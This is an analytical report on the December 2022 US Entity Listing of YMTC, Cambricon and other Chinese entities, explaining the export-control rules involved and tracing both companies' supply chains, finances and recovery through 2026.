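# The December 2022 US Entity Listing of YMTC, Cambricon and 34 Other Entities

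## What the December 2022 rule restricted, and for whom

On 16 December 2022 the United States added 36 organisations, 35 in China and one in Japan, to its Entity List. Foreign parties on the list may not receive controlled American goods, software or technology without a government licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, keeps the list. The best-known additions were Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) and Cambricon. YMTC, based in Wuhan, makes NAND flash, the memory that keeps data without power in phones, solid-state drives and data centres. Cambricon, based in Beijing, designs chips for artificial intelligence (AI), and BIS listed ten of its companies separately. The other additions included a maker of chipmaking machines, military research institutes and a surveillance company.

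YMTC runs its own factories and relied on foreign suppliers for tools, parts and servicing. Cambricon designs chips but does not make them, so it relied on a foreign foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by other firms. BIS set different legal terms for the two firms, and those terms determine what the listing could be expected to achieve against each.

### How the Entity List works

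The interagency End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the list and who comes off. Commerce chairs it, and the other members are State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. According to BIS's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List and Conforming Removal* (2022), the rule that made the December listings, the committee adds a name by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one or change its terms, so a single department can keep a company on the list.

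To list a company, the committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the company has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. It does not have to find that the company broke the law. Export control law exempts BIS from the usual duty to publish a draft rule and take comments. BIS released this rule on 15 December, and it took effect the next day, with an exception for goods already on their way aboard a carrier.

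All 36 entries carry the same basic licence requirement, which covers every item "subject to the EAR", the Export Administration Regulations. These items include far more than weapons and advanced chips. American-made goods count wherever in the world they are, and so do some foreign-made ones. The requirement applies to exports from the United States, re-exports from a third country and transfers inside China, whenever the listed company is a party to the deal. An American office computer that most Chinese firms could buy without a licence requires one if YMTC is the customer. The list restricts what a company may receive but does not forbid anyone to buy its products.

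BIS reviews licence applications for all 36 entities under a presumption of denial, which means that officials refuse a licence unless there is strong reason to grant it. In the same rule, BIS imposed a stricter policy of denial, covering everything except basic food and medicine, on two Chinese entities already on the list. It accused them of continuing to supply Russia after the invasion of Ukraine.

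### The October controls and the Unverified List

The listings came ten weeks after a much broader set of controls, and officials presented the two as one campaign. In BIS's *Commerce Adds 36 to Entity List* (2022), the press release for the December rule, Under Secretary Alan Estevez described the listings as "building on the actions we took in October". Assistant Secretary Thea Kendler said the aim was "to deny the PRC access to advanced technologies" for military modernisation and human rights abuses. Critics and supporters often call this a chokepoint strategy, which means slowing a rival's industry by denying it the few inputs it cannot make or buy elsewhere.

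Kendler and Estevez spoke of military use rather than Chinese chipmaking itself. BIS (2022) went further in the October rule. It argued that China's blending of civilian and military industry made it hard to tell which goods would end up in weapons, and that the ability to produce advanced chips in China would itself be contrary to US national security. By that standard, the controls have to be judged on what Chinese factories can make as well as what the Chinese army can buy.

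The October rule, dated 7 October 2022, required licences for high-performance AI chips, for computers containing them and for certain chipmaking tools bound for China. It also required a licence for any item subject to the EAR if the supplier knew that the item would help develop or produce chips at a Chinese plant working above set technical levels:

- processor-type ("logic") chips at the 16/14-nanometre generation or finer, or with non-planar transistors;
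- DRAM, the working memory of computers, at 18 nanometres half-pitch or less;
- NAND flash with 128 layers or more.

NAND makers raise capacity by stacking layers of memory cells, so the layer count roughly indicates how advanced a product is. A supplier that did not know what a plant made still needed a licence to provide it with chipmaking equipment, materials, software or technology. BIS applied a presumption of denial to these licence applications too, except for plants whose owners were headquartered in the United States or certain friendly countries, which it reviewed case by case.

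The rule also required "US persons", a category that includes American citizens and companies, to get a licence to ship, arrange the shipment of or service even wholly foreign equipment for a plant above those levels. A NAND plant at 128 layers had therefore lost easy access to American tools and engineers before the December listings. The Entity Listing removed the technical threshold for YMTC. The licence requirement now applied to the company by name, regardless of the product's layer count or the type of item, and covered even office equipment.

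YMTC had also been on the Unverified List, where BIS puts foreign parties whose use of US goods it has been unable to check. BIS wrote that it added YMTC to the Entity List "for reasons not related to the prevention of an end ..." and took it off the Unverified List only because it does not keep one party on both. The same was true of Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's maker of lithography machines. Under a policy clarified in October 2022, BIS could add a company to the Entity List if a foreign government persistently blocked such checks. BIS moved nine Russian parties to the Entity List that day because Russia had prevented checks, and cleared 25 Chinese parties after successful ones.

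### The 36 entries and the reasons for them

BIS gave its reasons group by group. The table follows the groups in the rule.

| Stated reason | Number | Entries | Footnote 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring or trying to acquire US items in support of China's military modernisation; described as major AI-chip entities that are, or have close ties to, government bodies supporting the military | 21 | Ten Cambricon companies; CETC Cloud; CETC LES; CETC's No. 28 Institute and its System Equipment Co.; three Nanjing LES companies; Chinese Academy of Sciences Institute of Computing Technology; Guangdong Qinzhi; Key Laboratory of Information Systems Engineering; Nanjing Aixi | Yes |
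| Acquiring or trying to acquire US items in support of military modernisation | 2 | SMEE; Shanghai Integrated Circuit Research and Development Center | No |
| Risk of diversion to an unnamed party on the Entity List | 1 | PXW Semiconductor | No |
| Risk of diversion to listed parties, including Huawei and Hikvision | 3 | YMTC; Yangtze Memory Technologies (Japan); Hefei Core Storage Electronic | No |
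| Acquiring or trying to acquire US items for military modernisation, with ties to hypersonic weapons, missile components or other military work | 7 | AVIC Research Institute for Special Structures of Aeronautical Composites; AZUP; Beijing HiFar; Beijing Machinery Industry Automation Research Institute; Beijing Vision Strategy; Shanghai Suowei; Zhongke Xinliang | No |
| Helping the illegal export of US electronics to Iran for military drones and missile systems | 1 | Beijing UniStrong | No |
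| Involvement in repression and surveillance in Xinjiang; enabling procurement for Iran's Revolutionary Guard | 1 | Tianjin Tiandi Weiye (Tiandy) | No |

BIS claimed that Cambricon, a commercial chip designer, had acquired or tried to acquire US items in support of the Chinese military's modernisation. A single paragraph makes the same claim about all 21 entities, including an institute of the state electronics group CETC. BIS did not cite any particular purchase or military customer of Cambricon's.

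BIS wrote that YMTC and its two affiliates posed a significant risk of *becoming* involved in harmful activity, because goods might pass through them to listed parties such as Huawei, the telecoms and electronics group, and Hikvision, the surveillance camera maker. It did not claim that YMTC had supported the military. In its press release, BIS warned that items "produced by these entities" could be diverted, which suggests that it was worried at least partly about YMTC's own memory chips ending up in Huawei's and Hikvision's products, and not just about American tools being passed along. BIS again published its conclusion without the facts behind it. The public case is thinner than the one against UniStrong, for which BIS named the kind of electronics, the destination and the use, but a significant risk is enough to meet the legal standard.

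The two companies were accused of different things, but the review policy for both is a presumption of denial. The legal difference between them is in the last column of the table.

### Footnote 4: what Cambricon's entry had and YMTC's lacked

Footnote 4 is attached to the licence column of a company's entry on the Entity List. It triggers one of the foreign direct product rules, which extend US export controls to goods made abroad based on the technology used to make them. BIS created the footnote 4 version in October 2022 and first applied it to 28 Chinese organisations already on the list, including supercomputing centres and AI companies such as SenseTime and Megvii. BIS reasoned that controls on US exports alone would miss the many supercomputer parts that manufacturers abroad make using US technology.

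A foreign-made item is restricted only if it meets two tests. First, the item must be the direct product of specified US technology or software, or be made by a plant, or a major component of a plant, that is itself the direct product of such technology or software. Second, the supplier must know that a footnote 4 company is a party to the transaction, or that the item will go into, or help to develop or produce, something such a company makes, buys or orders.

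A Taiwanese foundry making a chip to Cambricon's design could need a US licence to deliver it, even if the chip contains no American parts and never enters the United States. The chip would meet the first test if the foundry etched and deposited its circuits with machines that are the direct product of specified US technology, and each machine was a major component of the plant. It would meet the second if the foundry knew that Cambricon had placed the order. The chip would then be subject to the EAR, and BIS would review the licence application with a presumption of denial. In its questions and answers on the older footnote 1 version of the rule, BIS confirmed that the rule applies to non-US companies.

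The October controls already contained a separate product rule for advanced computing chips bound for China, which applies without a listing. That rule covers only chips that meet a performance threshold. Because Footnote 4 has no such threshold, a Cambricon chip too slow for the October rule still needs a licence.

Suppose a Japanese company was selling YMTC a $10 million machine in December 2022, and the machine contained American valves and controllers worth $1 million. YMTC's entry has no footnote 4, so the use of US technology in making the machine does not by itself make it subject to the EAR. Unless some other product rule applies, the machine is subject to the EAR only if its controlled American content exceeds the *de minimis* threshold, which for most goods going to China is 25 percent of the product's value. At 10 percent, the machine is below the threshold and the seller needs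 no US licence. If the American parts were worth $3 million, or 30 percent, the whole machine would be subject to the EAR and the presumption of denial would apply.

Even the first sale came with restrictions. Under the October rule on US persons, an American engineer employed by the Japanese company needed a licence to install or service the machine at a plant making 128-layer NAND. The company also needed a licence to send YMTC a replacement American valve separately, because the valve would then be an American item and the threshold for finished foreign machines would not apply to it.

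After the listing, YMTC could still legally buy a Japanese tool with some American content, but Cambricon could not buy a chip from a Taiwanese foundry even if it had no American content. BIS did not explain why it left footnote 4 off YMTC's listing. One plausible reason is that the footnote was designed around advanced computing, where the key input is a finished chip from a foreign foundry.

### How the listing's reach has changed since

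BIS narrowed that opening with two rules on 2 December 2024. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) created a foreign direct product rule for chipmaking tools. The rule applies by destination, covering certain foreign-made equipment when the supplier knows that it is going to China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *BIS Further Targets China’s Ability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024). The new controls extend to tools made with US technology and to tools with an essential component, such as a chip, that nobody could have produced without that technology. Suppliers of those tools can no longer rely on a 10 percent share of American parts to avoid the controls.

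The Japanese seller may still be exempt. Japan and the Netherlands, home to the most important non-American toolmakers, obtained exemptions in exchange for expected controls of their own, according to The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024). Whether their companies can make a sale therefore depends heavily on what the Japanese and Dutch governments choose to restrict. BIS justified the tightening partly by China's response to the earlier controls, which included funding domestic toolmakers and building facilities as alternative suppliers to chip plants.

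The companion rule, BIS's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024), added 140 entities and modified 14 existing entries. It also gave 16 companies a new designation, footnote 5, which extends their licence requirement to certain foreign-made chipmaking items. Nine of these companies were newly listed, and YMTC was not among them. The other seven were already on the list, but BIS's summary of the rule does not name them. YMTC probably kept its 2022 terms, but this is unconfirmed. The destination-based tool rule applies to YMTC either way.

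A rule of 19 November 2026 also affects Cambricon. Foundries already had to presume that certain advanced logic chips fall in the controlled data-centre class unless they could show otherwise. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule narrows the ways to rebut that presumption for chips from designers BIS has not approved or authorised, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. A Taiwanese foundry with an order from Cambricon therefore faces these limits in addition to footnote 4.

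The largest potential expansion of the restrictions is suspended. The Entity List has traditionally applied to the companies it names and not automatically to their subsidiaries, which is why BIS listed ten Cambricon companies individually in 2022. In September 2025, BIS issued a rule extending the restrictions to affiliates at least half owned by listed companies, then suspended it that November for a year. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of the suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) links the extension to the trade truce between the two countries.

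New listings have slowed as well. Washington has held off listing the AI company DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other firms that officials had prepared to list in 2025, according to a Reuters report relayed in TechNews' *DeepSeek、長鑫存儲逃過一劫？* (2026). None of this loosened the 2022 entries. But while the suspension lasts, a YMTC or Cambricon subsidiary that BIS has not named is not automatically subject to its parent's restrictions, unless it is simply receiving goods on the parent's behalf.

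## What happened to YMTC after the listing

How much the loss of American tools hurt YMTC depended on which steps of its process needed them.

### How YMTC makes flash memory

3D NAND stacks memory cells on top of one another, while older flash chips had them side by side on a flat surface. To make it, a manufacturer deposits hundreds of alternating films of two insulating materials on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. It then etches billions of narrow holes through the whole stack, lines each hole with films that can trap electric charge, and fills the core with silicon. Finally, it dissolves one of the insulators and replaces it with metal. A memory cell forms wherever a hole passes through a metal layer, so each extra layer adds cells without anything having to shrink.

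Etching the holes is the hard part because they are dozens of times deeper than they are wide, and a hole that bends or narrows on the way down spoils the cells along it. To reach higher layer counts, manufacturers often build the stack in two or more sections and then have to line up the holes in each upper section with those below.

In 2022 two American companies, Lam Research and Applied Materials, were leading suppliers of etching and deposition machines, competing with Japan's Tokyo Electron. A third American company, KLA, dominated inspection equipment, which finds defects between manufacturing steps. The lithography machines that print circuit patterns came mainly from ASML in the Netherlands and from Nikon and Canon in Japan. ASML has never shipped China the extreme-ultraviolet machines used for the most advanced processors, but 3D NAND does not need them because it gains capacity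 by stacking memory cells in more layers. YMTC therefore depended on the United States most heavily for etching, deposition and inspection equipment. China already had its own makers of etching and deposition tools, notably Naura and Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment (AMEC).

YMTC developed a method it calls Xtacking. A NAND chip needs ordinary circuits to read and write its memory cells, and manufacturers have usually built these on the same wafer as the memory, where they must withstand the heat of making the memory stack. YMTC makes the memory and the circuits on separate wafers, turns one over onto the other, and joins them through a dense grid of tiny copper contacts. This lets it choose the best process for each wafer, but it has to process a second wafer, align the two very precisely, and still etch deep holes in the memory wafer.

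YMTC introduced the third version, Xtacking 3.0, in 2022 and became one of the first companies in the world to offer NAND with more than 200 layers, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *长江存储科创板IPO审核状态变更为“已问询”，距受理仅9个工作日* (2026). The controls therefore came just after YMTC had caught up with the leading companies on layer count.

### The damage, and which rule caused it

Much of the best-known damage to YMTC came before the Entity Listing. *KLA to stop chip tool supply to customers in China* (Roh and Bae, 2022), citing Reuters, reports that KLA told its staff in China to stop sales and service to plants making NAND of 128 layers or more from the night of 11 October 2022, four days after the broader controls. In the same week, Applied Materials, KLA and Lam were withdrawing their employees from YMTC or preparing to, according to Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China's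 Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban*. Toolmakers' engineers often work inside a customer's factory and help fine-tune the process, so YMTC lost know-how as well as repairs. One of Bloomberg's sources expected YMTC to keep some lines running on stockpiled components.

YMTC also lost American employees in core technical posts, some of them central to its advances in NAND, who left in October after becoming subject to that month's rule on US persons, Benzinga reported, citing the Financial Times. Its longtime chief executive Simon Yang, who holds a US passport, had stepped down before the rule.

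Nikkei reported on 17 October that Apple had frozen a plan to buy YMTC's memory, according to the Inquirer's *Apple freezes plans to use China's YMTC chips* (2022). The chips were at first meant only for iPhones sold in China, but Apple had considered buying up to 40 percent of the NAND for all iPhones from YMTC. It had already finished testing YMTC's 128-layer chip, the South China Morning Post reported. No export rule stopped Apple from buying the chip, according to the newspaper's *Apple drops China’s YMTC as memory chip supplier amid US trade sanctions*. But the October controls on chip plants began at exactly 128 layers, which put YMTC's future supply in doubt, and Senator Marco Rubio had warned Apple against the deal. The lost order was an indirect effect of those controls and the politics around them, and can't have been caused by the listing, which came two months later.

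The market research firm TrendForce revised its forecast for YMTC twice that autumn, which gives a rough way to separate the effects of the Unverified List and the Entity List. It first expected YMTC's output, measured in bits of storage, to grow by 60 percent in 2023, according to TimesTech. It cut that to 18 percent after YMTC went on the Unverified List, and to a 7 percent decline after the Entity Listing, Blocks and Files reported. The first cut was 42 percentage points and the second was 25, so TrendForce made well over half of its downgrade before BIS put YMTC on the Entity List. BIS announced the Unverified List entry and the October controls together, so the first cut probably reflects both. The forecasts are also an analyst's expectations in a falling market, not measured losses.

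After the listing, YMTC could no longer rely on American spare parts and technical support, even for its older production lines. Air Freight News' *Chinese chipmaker asks suppliers to buy back banned gear* reports that in June 2023 YMTC's chairman, Chen Nanxiang, asked suppliers to buy back machines and components that the company had bought legally but could no longer use.

The cuts of early 2023 are harder to attribute to the listing. YMTC laid off 5 to 10 percent of its staff "in almost all departments", according to a dismissed employee quoted in Cao and Pan's *Top Chinese memory chip maker YMTC said to be laying off*. The article puts the workforce at nearly 6,000, which would mean several hundred jobs. Caixin's *Yangtze Memory Kicks Terminated Workers Out of Apartments* (2023) gives the same percentages but a workforce of more than 10,000, so the number could be closer to a thousand.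 Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Flash Maker Slashes Jobs Amid Sanctions* cautiously repeated rumours that YMTC had also cancelled or delayed a factory in Wuhan. But the American memory maker Micron, which was not under such controls, also announced a cut of about 10 percent of its workforce in December 2022, as Fortune (2022) reported. Memory prices had collapsed everywhere, so YMTC would probably have cut jobs in 2023 even without the listing.

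Over four months, YMTC cancelled up to 70 percent of its orders from Naura, a Chinese toolmaker, according to an industry source cited by Pan in *Tech war*. A policy of self-reliance would suggest buying more from Chinese suppliers, but Arisa Liu of the Taiwan Institute of Economic Research told Pan that YMTC might be buying less because sanctions had made its production and sales so uncertain. Another, simpler reason may be that a production line needs every one of its tools, so a Chinese etcher is of little use in a line missing its American inspection system.

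YMTC's parent company lost 19.18 billion yuan in 2023, more than its entire revenue of 18.74 billion. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making the goods, was still positive at 5.45 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's YMTC aims to become the world's largest NAND maker*. Revenue therefore exceeded direct costs by about a billion yuan, so most of the loss must have come from other expenses, such as research, interest or write-downs. The published totals don't show how much of the loss came from the slump and how much from stranded equipment.

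### How YMTC recovered

State money kept the company going. 金融界, citing the prospectus, reported that two investment companies from its home province, Hubei Changsheng and Wuhan Xinfei, own 26.54 and 25.35 percent of the parent, and that the two phases of China's national chip fund together own about 23 percent. From 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, the company spent 96.39 billion yuan on factories, equipment and other long-term assets. Its combined net profit for 2023 through 2025 was only 1.8 billion yuan, because the 2023 loss offset nearly all of the next two years' profits. The company would have had more cash to invest than that, since depreciation lowers profit without using cash. The rest had to come from shareholders and lenders who backed it despite the sanctions and its 2023 loss.

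YMTC also turned back to Chinese toolmakers. By April 2023 it was planning to make advanced 3D NAND with domestic equipment, according to sources cited in the South China Morning Post's *Tech war* (2023). A month later DIGITIMES described a secret project called "Wudang Mountain", in which YMTC worked with local suppliers and used local government funds. The effort has since become more open. In August 2026 seventeen semiconductor companies signed projects worth more than 6 billion yuan near YMTC's factories, according to DIGITIMES's *YMTC builds China chip supply chain around Wuhan fabs with 'Wutong Tree'* (2026).

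The equipment in YMTC's new factories is the clearest measure of progress. Reuters' sources said Chinese companies supplied just over half of the tools at its third factory, which was due to start up in 2026 (relayed in Jornal 24 Horas, *YMTC planeja usar até 70% de equipamentos chineses em nova fábrica*, 2026). YMTC wants Chinese companies to supply at least 60 percent, and perhaps 70 percent, of the tools at its fourth. Construction of that factory is due to begin in 2027, and YMTC had not placed formal orders by early November 2026.

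Those figures also mean that almost half of the equipment in a factory opening four years after the listing is foreign. Some of it may date from before the listing, and some may be Japanese or European machinery that YMTC was free to buy. Chinese suppliers already provide much of the equipment YMTC uses to clean and polish wafers, but lithography machines and the more sophisticated inspection systems still come from abroad. In 2023, Li Jinxiang of the Shanghai chipmaker GTA Semiconductor named lithography and measurement among the steps that Chinese toolmakers could not equip, according to DIGITIMES.

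The percentages are therefore a poor guide to independence. A cutoff could still stop a factory with 70 percent Chinese tools, because the factory cannot make chips without lithography.

YMTC passed the layer count at which the October rule tried to hold it. Its 232-layer chip went into mass production, according to Tom's Hardware's *Yangtze Memory Technologies*, and its fourth factory is to make chips with more than 300 layers, mainly for data centres and AI. That factory could be ahead of the Korean companies' plants in China. Samsung is converting its Xi'an plant to 286 layers, and SK Hynix is upgrading one in Dalian from 192 layers to 240 or more. The comparison favours YMTC, because these plants need yearly permission from Washington to import American machines and are not necessarily the Korean companies' best.

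YMTC's sales have grown along with its technology. The consultancy Omdia put its share of the Chinese NAND market at 38.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026, up from 28 percent in 2025 and ahead of Samsung. YMTC had 14 percent of worldwide shipments, according to Counterpoint Research figures reported in *CXMT 이어 中 YMTC도 IPO 본격화⋯6.8조원 조달 추진* (황, 2026). It narrowly passed Japan's Kioxia for third place, behind Samsung at 25 percent and SK Hynix at 22. YMTC has told investors that it aims to be the largest NAND producer by the end of 2027, which would require it to nearly double its share. It also plans a fifth factory. Its third, fourth and fifth factories together are meant to process about 300,000 wafers a month, which would more than double its capacity.

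### Prices and the 2026 profits

In August 2026 YMTC's parent applied to sell shares in Shanghai and published a prospectus with these results:

| Period | Revenue (billion yuan) | Net profit (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18.74 | −19.18 |
| 2024 | 45.20 | 6.77 |
| 2025 | 63.19 | 14.21 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 47.04 | 33.38 |

In three months the company took in about three-quarters as much revenue as in all of 2025 and earned more than twice that year's profit. These results were helped by soaring memory prices, as builders of AI data centres bought up storage, and do not prove that YMTC had overcome the controls. YMTC's average NAND price in the first quarter was 173 percent above its 2025 average, according to Reuters figures in 황's report, and its gross margin rose from 35.3 to 76.8 percent.

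Almost all of the improvement in YMTC's margin came from higher prices. Suppose a unit of memory sold for 100 yuan in 2025. At a margin of 35.3 percent, it cost about 65 yuan to make. In early 2026 the same unit sold for 273 yuan, and at a margin of 76.8 percent it cost about 63 yuan to make. The cost fell by about 2 percent while the price nearly tripled. If the cost had not fallen, the margin would still have reached about 76.3 percent.

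First-quarter revenue was about three times the 2025 quarterly average, mostly because prices rose. Adjusted for price, YMTC sold roughly 9 percent more memory. Its factories were running at 98 percent of capacity, so it had little more to sell. At 2025 prices, gross profit for the quarter would have been around 6 billion yuan instead of 36 billion.

The calculation assumes that YMTC sold a similar mix of products in both periods and that NAND made up nearly all of its revenue. The second assumption looks safe enough because YMTC brings in more than 90 percent of the parent's revenue, and the 78.73 percent margin on NAND was close to the group's. The first is less certain. If YMTC moved towards data-centre drives that cost more to build, it may have cut manufacturing costs for comparable products by more than 2 percent, though this would not change where most of the profit came from.

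So the 2026 profits are weak evidence about export controls. They matter more for what YMTC can afford to do next. The offering is meant to raise 33 billion yuan, with 20.8 billion for upgrading production lines and 12.2 billion for research. A single quarter at these prices brought in slightly more than the full 33 billion. The Shanghai exchange accepted the application on 21 August and had moved it to the questioning stage by 3 September, the latest step reported. YMTC still needed the exchange's approval and registration with the securities regulator before it could sell shares.

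### What YMTC shows about the chokepoint strategy

TrendForce (2022) made the boldest prediction that the controls would succeed. In December 2022, it expected YMTC to be confined to mainland China, seriously hindered in moving to higher layer counts, and unable to gain share by expanding. Its analysts also suggested that the company might leave the 3D NAND market. The forecast was wrong about where YMTC would be after three years. By early 2026, YMTC ranked third in the world by both sales and shipments, according to TrendForce's own data.

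One could argue from this that the controls backfired by giving Chinese toolmakers a large customer that American companies used to serve. In *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools*, the DIGITIMES journalist Li (2026) calls YMTC a key example of the accelerating shift to domestic equipment, though according to the same headline, advanced NAND still depends on foreign technology. The factory figures support the claim that YMTC is substituting domestic tools, but it is less clear how much of this the controls caused. Beijing was already spending tens of billions of dollars on a domestic chip industry in 2022, and the controls' immediate effect on Naura was cancelled orders and a falling share price. The controls probably sped up a shift that was already under way, since YMTC could no longer choose to buy the better American machines.

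The controls probably delayed YMTC and reduced its sales, although it recovered and became a leading producer. Their effect should be judged against how YMTC would have done without them. In the autumn of 2022, it had a chip of more than 200 layers, had completed Apple's qualification process and was forecast to grow by 60 percent. It then lost the Apple plan and many of its engineers, and held machines it could not use. TrendForce expected YMTC's rivals to be making chips of up to 300 layers or more in 2024, while construction of YMTC's factory for such chips will not begin until 2027. A delay of a few years is plausible, but the exact length is uncertain because YMTC could make such chips sooner on an existing line and the slump would have slowed its expansion anyway.

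A defender of the strategy can argue that YMTC never fully lost access to foreign tools. Its entry lacked footnote 4, so it could buy many foreign machines for two years, until the December 2024 tool rule. Nearly half of the equipment in its third factory is foreign. On this view, YMTC's success is weak evidence of what a complete denial of tools would have done.

The argument about a complete denial is fair, but it should not be used to defend the policy that Washington actually ran. The United States does not make every essential tool, so any cutoff depends on Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies lose sales if their governments take part. TrendForce said in 2022 that Dutch and Japanese limits on lithography could hurt YMTC further. A strategy that works only with full cooperation from allies has to be judged partly on whether it gets that cooperation. NAND was also a favourable case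 for China, since making it requires no extreme-ultraviolet lithography and relies on the kinds of machine that Naura and AMEC were already learning to make. YMTC's recovery is therefore weaker evidence about advanced processors than about memory.

YMTC's fourth factory will be a better test of the controls than anything so far, because the company has yet to order its tools and so cannot rely mainly on purchases made before the controls. The 2024 rule on foreign-made equipment will also apply from the start. If allied governments withheld lithography and inspection machines, the factory could not open even if 70 percent of its equipment were Chinese.

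## What happened to Cambricon and the other main firms

After the listing, YMTC could still run the machines it owned, but Cambricon owned none and paid other companies to make its chips. It designs AI accelerators, which are processors built for the huge volumes of arithmetic inside AI models. Under the footnote 4 rule, a foundry outside China needed a US licence to fill Cambricon's orders, so the company had to find a new manufacturer before it could sell a new generation of chips.

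### Rebuilding the supply chain

Chip designers use specialised software and often license ready-made circuit blocks from other firms. American companies lead the market for this software, and from 16 December 2022 they needed a licence to sell Cambricon new copies, updates or support. It is not publicly known what Cambricon uses now. Cambricon (寒武纪) warns in its 2025 annual report, *2025年年度报告* (2026), that the listing puts its supply chain at risk, but the report does not name its largest suppliers.

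TSMC of Taiwan, the world's leading foundry, made Cambricon's earlier data-centre chips, some of them on a 7-nanometre process. Cambricon depends on SMIC, China's largest foundry, for the newer Siyuan 590 and 690, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. SMIC's N+2 process is also 7-nanometre, so Cambricon stayed at about the same manufacturing generation as before the listing, while TSMC moved on to 2 nanometres.

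As written, footnote 4 also covers SMIC, because SMIC's plants contain American machines. But BIS has little leverage over a Chinese foundry that has been on the Entity List since 2020. The rule mainly constrains companies such as TSMC, which could lose American suppliers and customers.

Next, a packaging company joins the processor to its memory on a base with very dense wiring. Cambricon cannot use TSMC's version of this technology and relies on Chinese packagers. This gap has been easier to narrow than the others. JCET, a large Chinese packager, raised its 2026 investment plan from 11 billion to 18.2 billion yuan, mostly for advanced packaging, according to 经济观察报's *海外代工受限，谁来承接国产芯片转回订单？* (2026).

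The memory itself is harder to replace. Accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of DRAM chips beside the processor that supply data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung dominate the supply. Footnote 4 could already stop them from selling HBM to Cambricon in 2022, and in December 2024 BIS extended its HBM controls to all of China. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume in late November 2026. Cambricon has not disclosed where it gets its HBM.

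BIS listed eleven companies in the Cambricon group, including Nanjing Aixi, a wholly owned subsidiary that appears in the rule without the Cambricon name. In July 2025 Cambricon closed its Hong Kong subsidiary, which was on the Entity List, and later that year it opened two new Chinese subsidiaries. The suspended affiliates rule would cover both new companies if it were in force.

### From losses to profit

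Cambricon had already lost its main customer, Huawei, which used its processor design in a 2017 phone chip. Such licensing at one point brought in more than 90 percent of Cambricon's revenue. After Huawei ended the arrangement, Cambricon relied mainly on computing clusters for governments and state-owned companies until 2023, according to *寒武纪：上半年暴赚23亿，下半年看交付* (金, 2026).

| Period | Revenue (billion yuan) | Net profit (billion yuan) |
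|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.73 | −1.26 |
| 2023 | 0.71 | −0.85 |
| 2024 | 1.17 | −0.45 |
| 2025 | 6.50 | 2.06 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 2.88 | 1.01 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 3.11 | 1.30 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 3.53 | 1.40 |

These figures come from the company's filings, including 寒武纪's *2026年第三季度报告* (2026). The 2022 loss comes from 严's *寒武纪首次年度盈利 营收同比增453%*, and the second-quarter 2026 data from 中国证券报's *国产AI芯片龙头，业绩同比增长147%，存货超百亿元* (2026).

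The listing took effect two weeks before the end of 2022, so it cannot have caused Cambricon's loss that year, the largest in the table. Revenue then fell by only about 3 percent in 2023. The listing more likely kept Cambricon from gaining new sales, because demand for AI chips rose sharply worldwide in 2023 and the company had just lost its foundry.

Cambricon cut staff and held down spending while it was losing money. Its research spending fell from about 1.12 billion yuan in 2023 to 1.07 billion in 2024, and it ended 2024 with 741 research staff. It has since hired again, reaching 1,007 by mid-2026, according to *寒武纪上半年营收、净利双双翻倍* (卜, 2026).

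Direct subsidies do not account for Cambricon's profits. Government grants equaled about 13 percent of its net profit in 2025 and 4 percent in the first half of 2026. Unlike YMTC, Cambricon did not profit from a jump in prices, since its gross margin stayed near 55 percent throughout the surge.

Five customers bought 88.66 percent of what Cambricon sold in 2025. The company does not name them, but it describes four as new that year. Those four spent about 4.5 billion yuan, equal to 85 percent of the year's growth in revenue. Tom's Hardware identifies ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as the largest customer, with more than half of all orders. That seems inconsistent with Cambricon's accounts, in which the largest customer makes up 26 percent of sales. ByteDance may buy through several server makers, or the Tom's Hardware figure may include orders Cambricon had not yet delivered.

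Cambricon made 127,673 chips and boards in 2025 and sold 117,436. According to TechRadar's *This Chinese chip giant is boosting production*, Bloomberg had expected about 142,000 and reported a target of 500,000 for 2026, including 300,000 of the Siyuan 590 and 690.

The company probably won't sell that many. In 2025 its revenue was about 55,000 yuan for each chip or board sold. At that average, its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 corresponds to roughly 172,000 units. Selling 500,000 would bring in nearly 28 billion yuan, but revenue for the year will be about 13 billion even if the fourth quarter matches the third. The unit estimate would be too low if Cambricon has cut prices or sold more of its cheaper models, and it leaves out chips made but not yet sold.

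### Why sales took off

US limits on Nvidia, the dominant American maker of AI chips, do not by themselves explain the timing of Cambricon's growth. Washington barred Nvidia's best chips from China in October 2022, yet Cambricon's revenue was still only about 0.12 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2024, judging by the fourteen-fold rise that Tom's Hardware reports for the same quarter a year later. It reached 1.11 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2025. Washington began requiring licences for the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for China, only in April 2025, after the jump. Chinese companies may have got by for two years on stockpiled and weaker Nvidia chips, which would mean the limits worked with a delay. But the growth in late 2024 also coincided with a new rush by China's internet companies to buy computing power for AI models.

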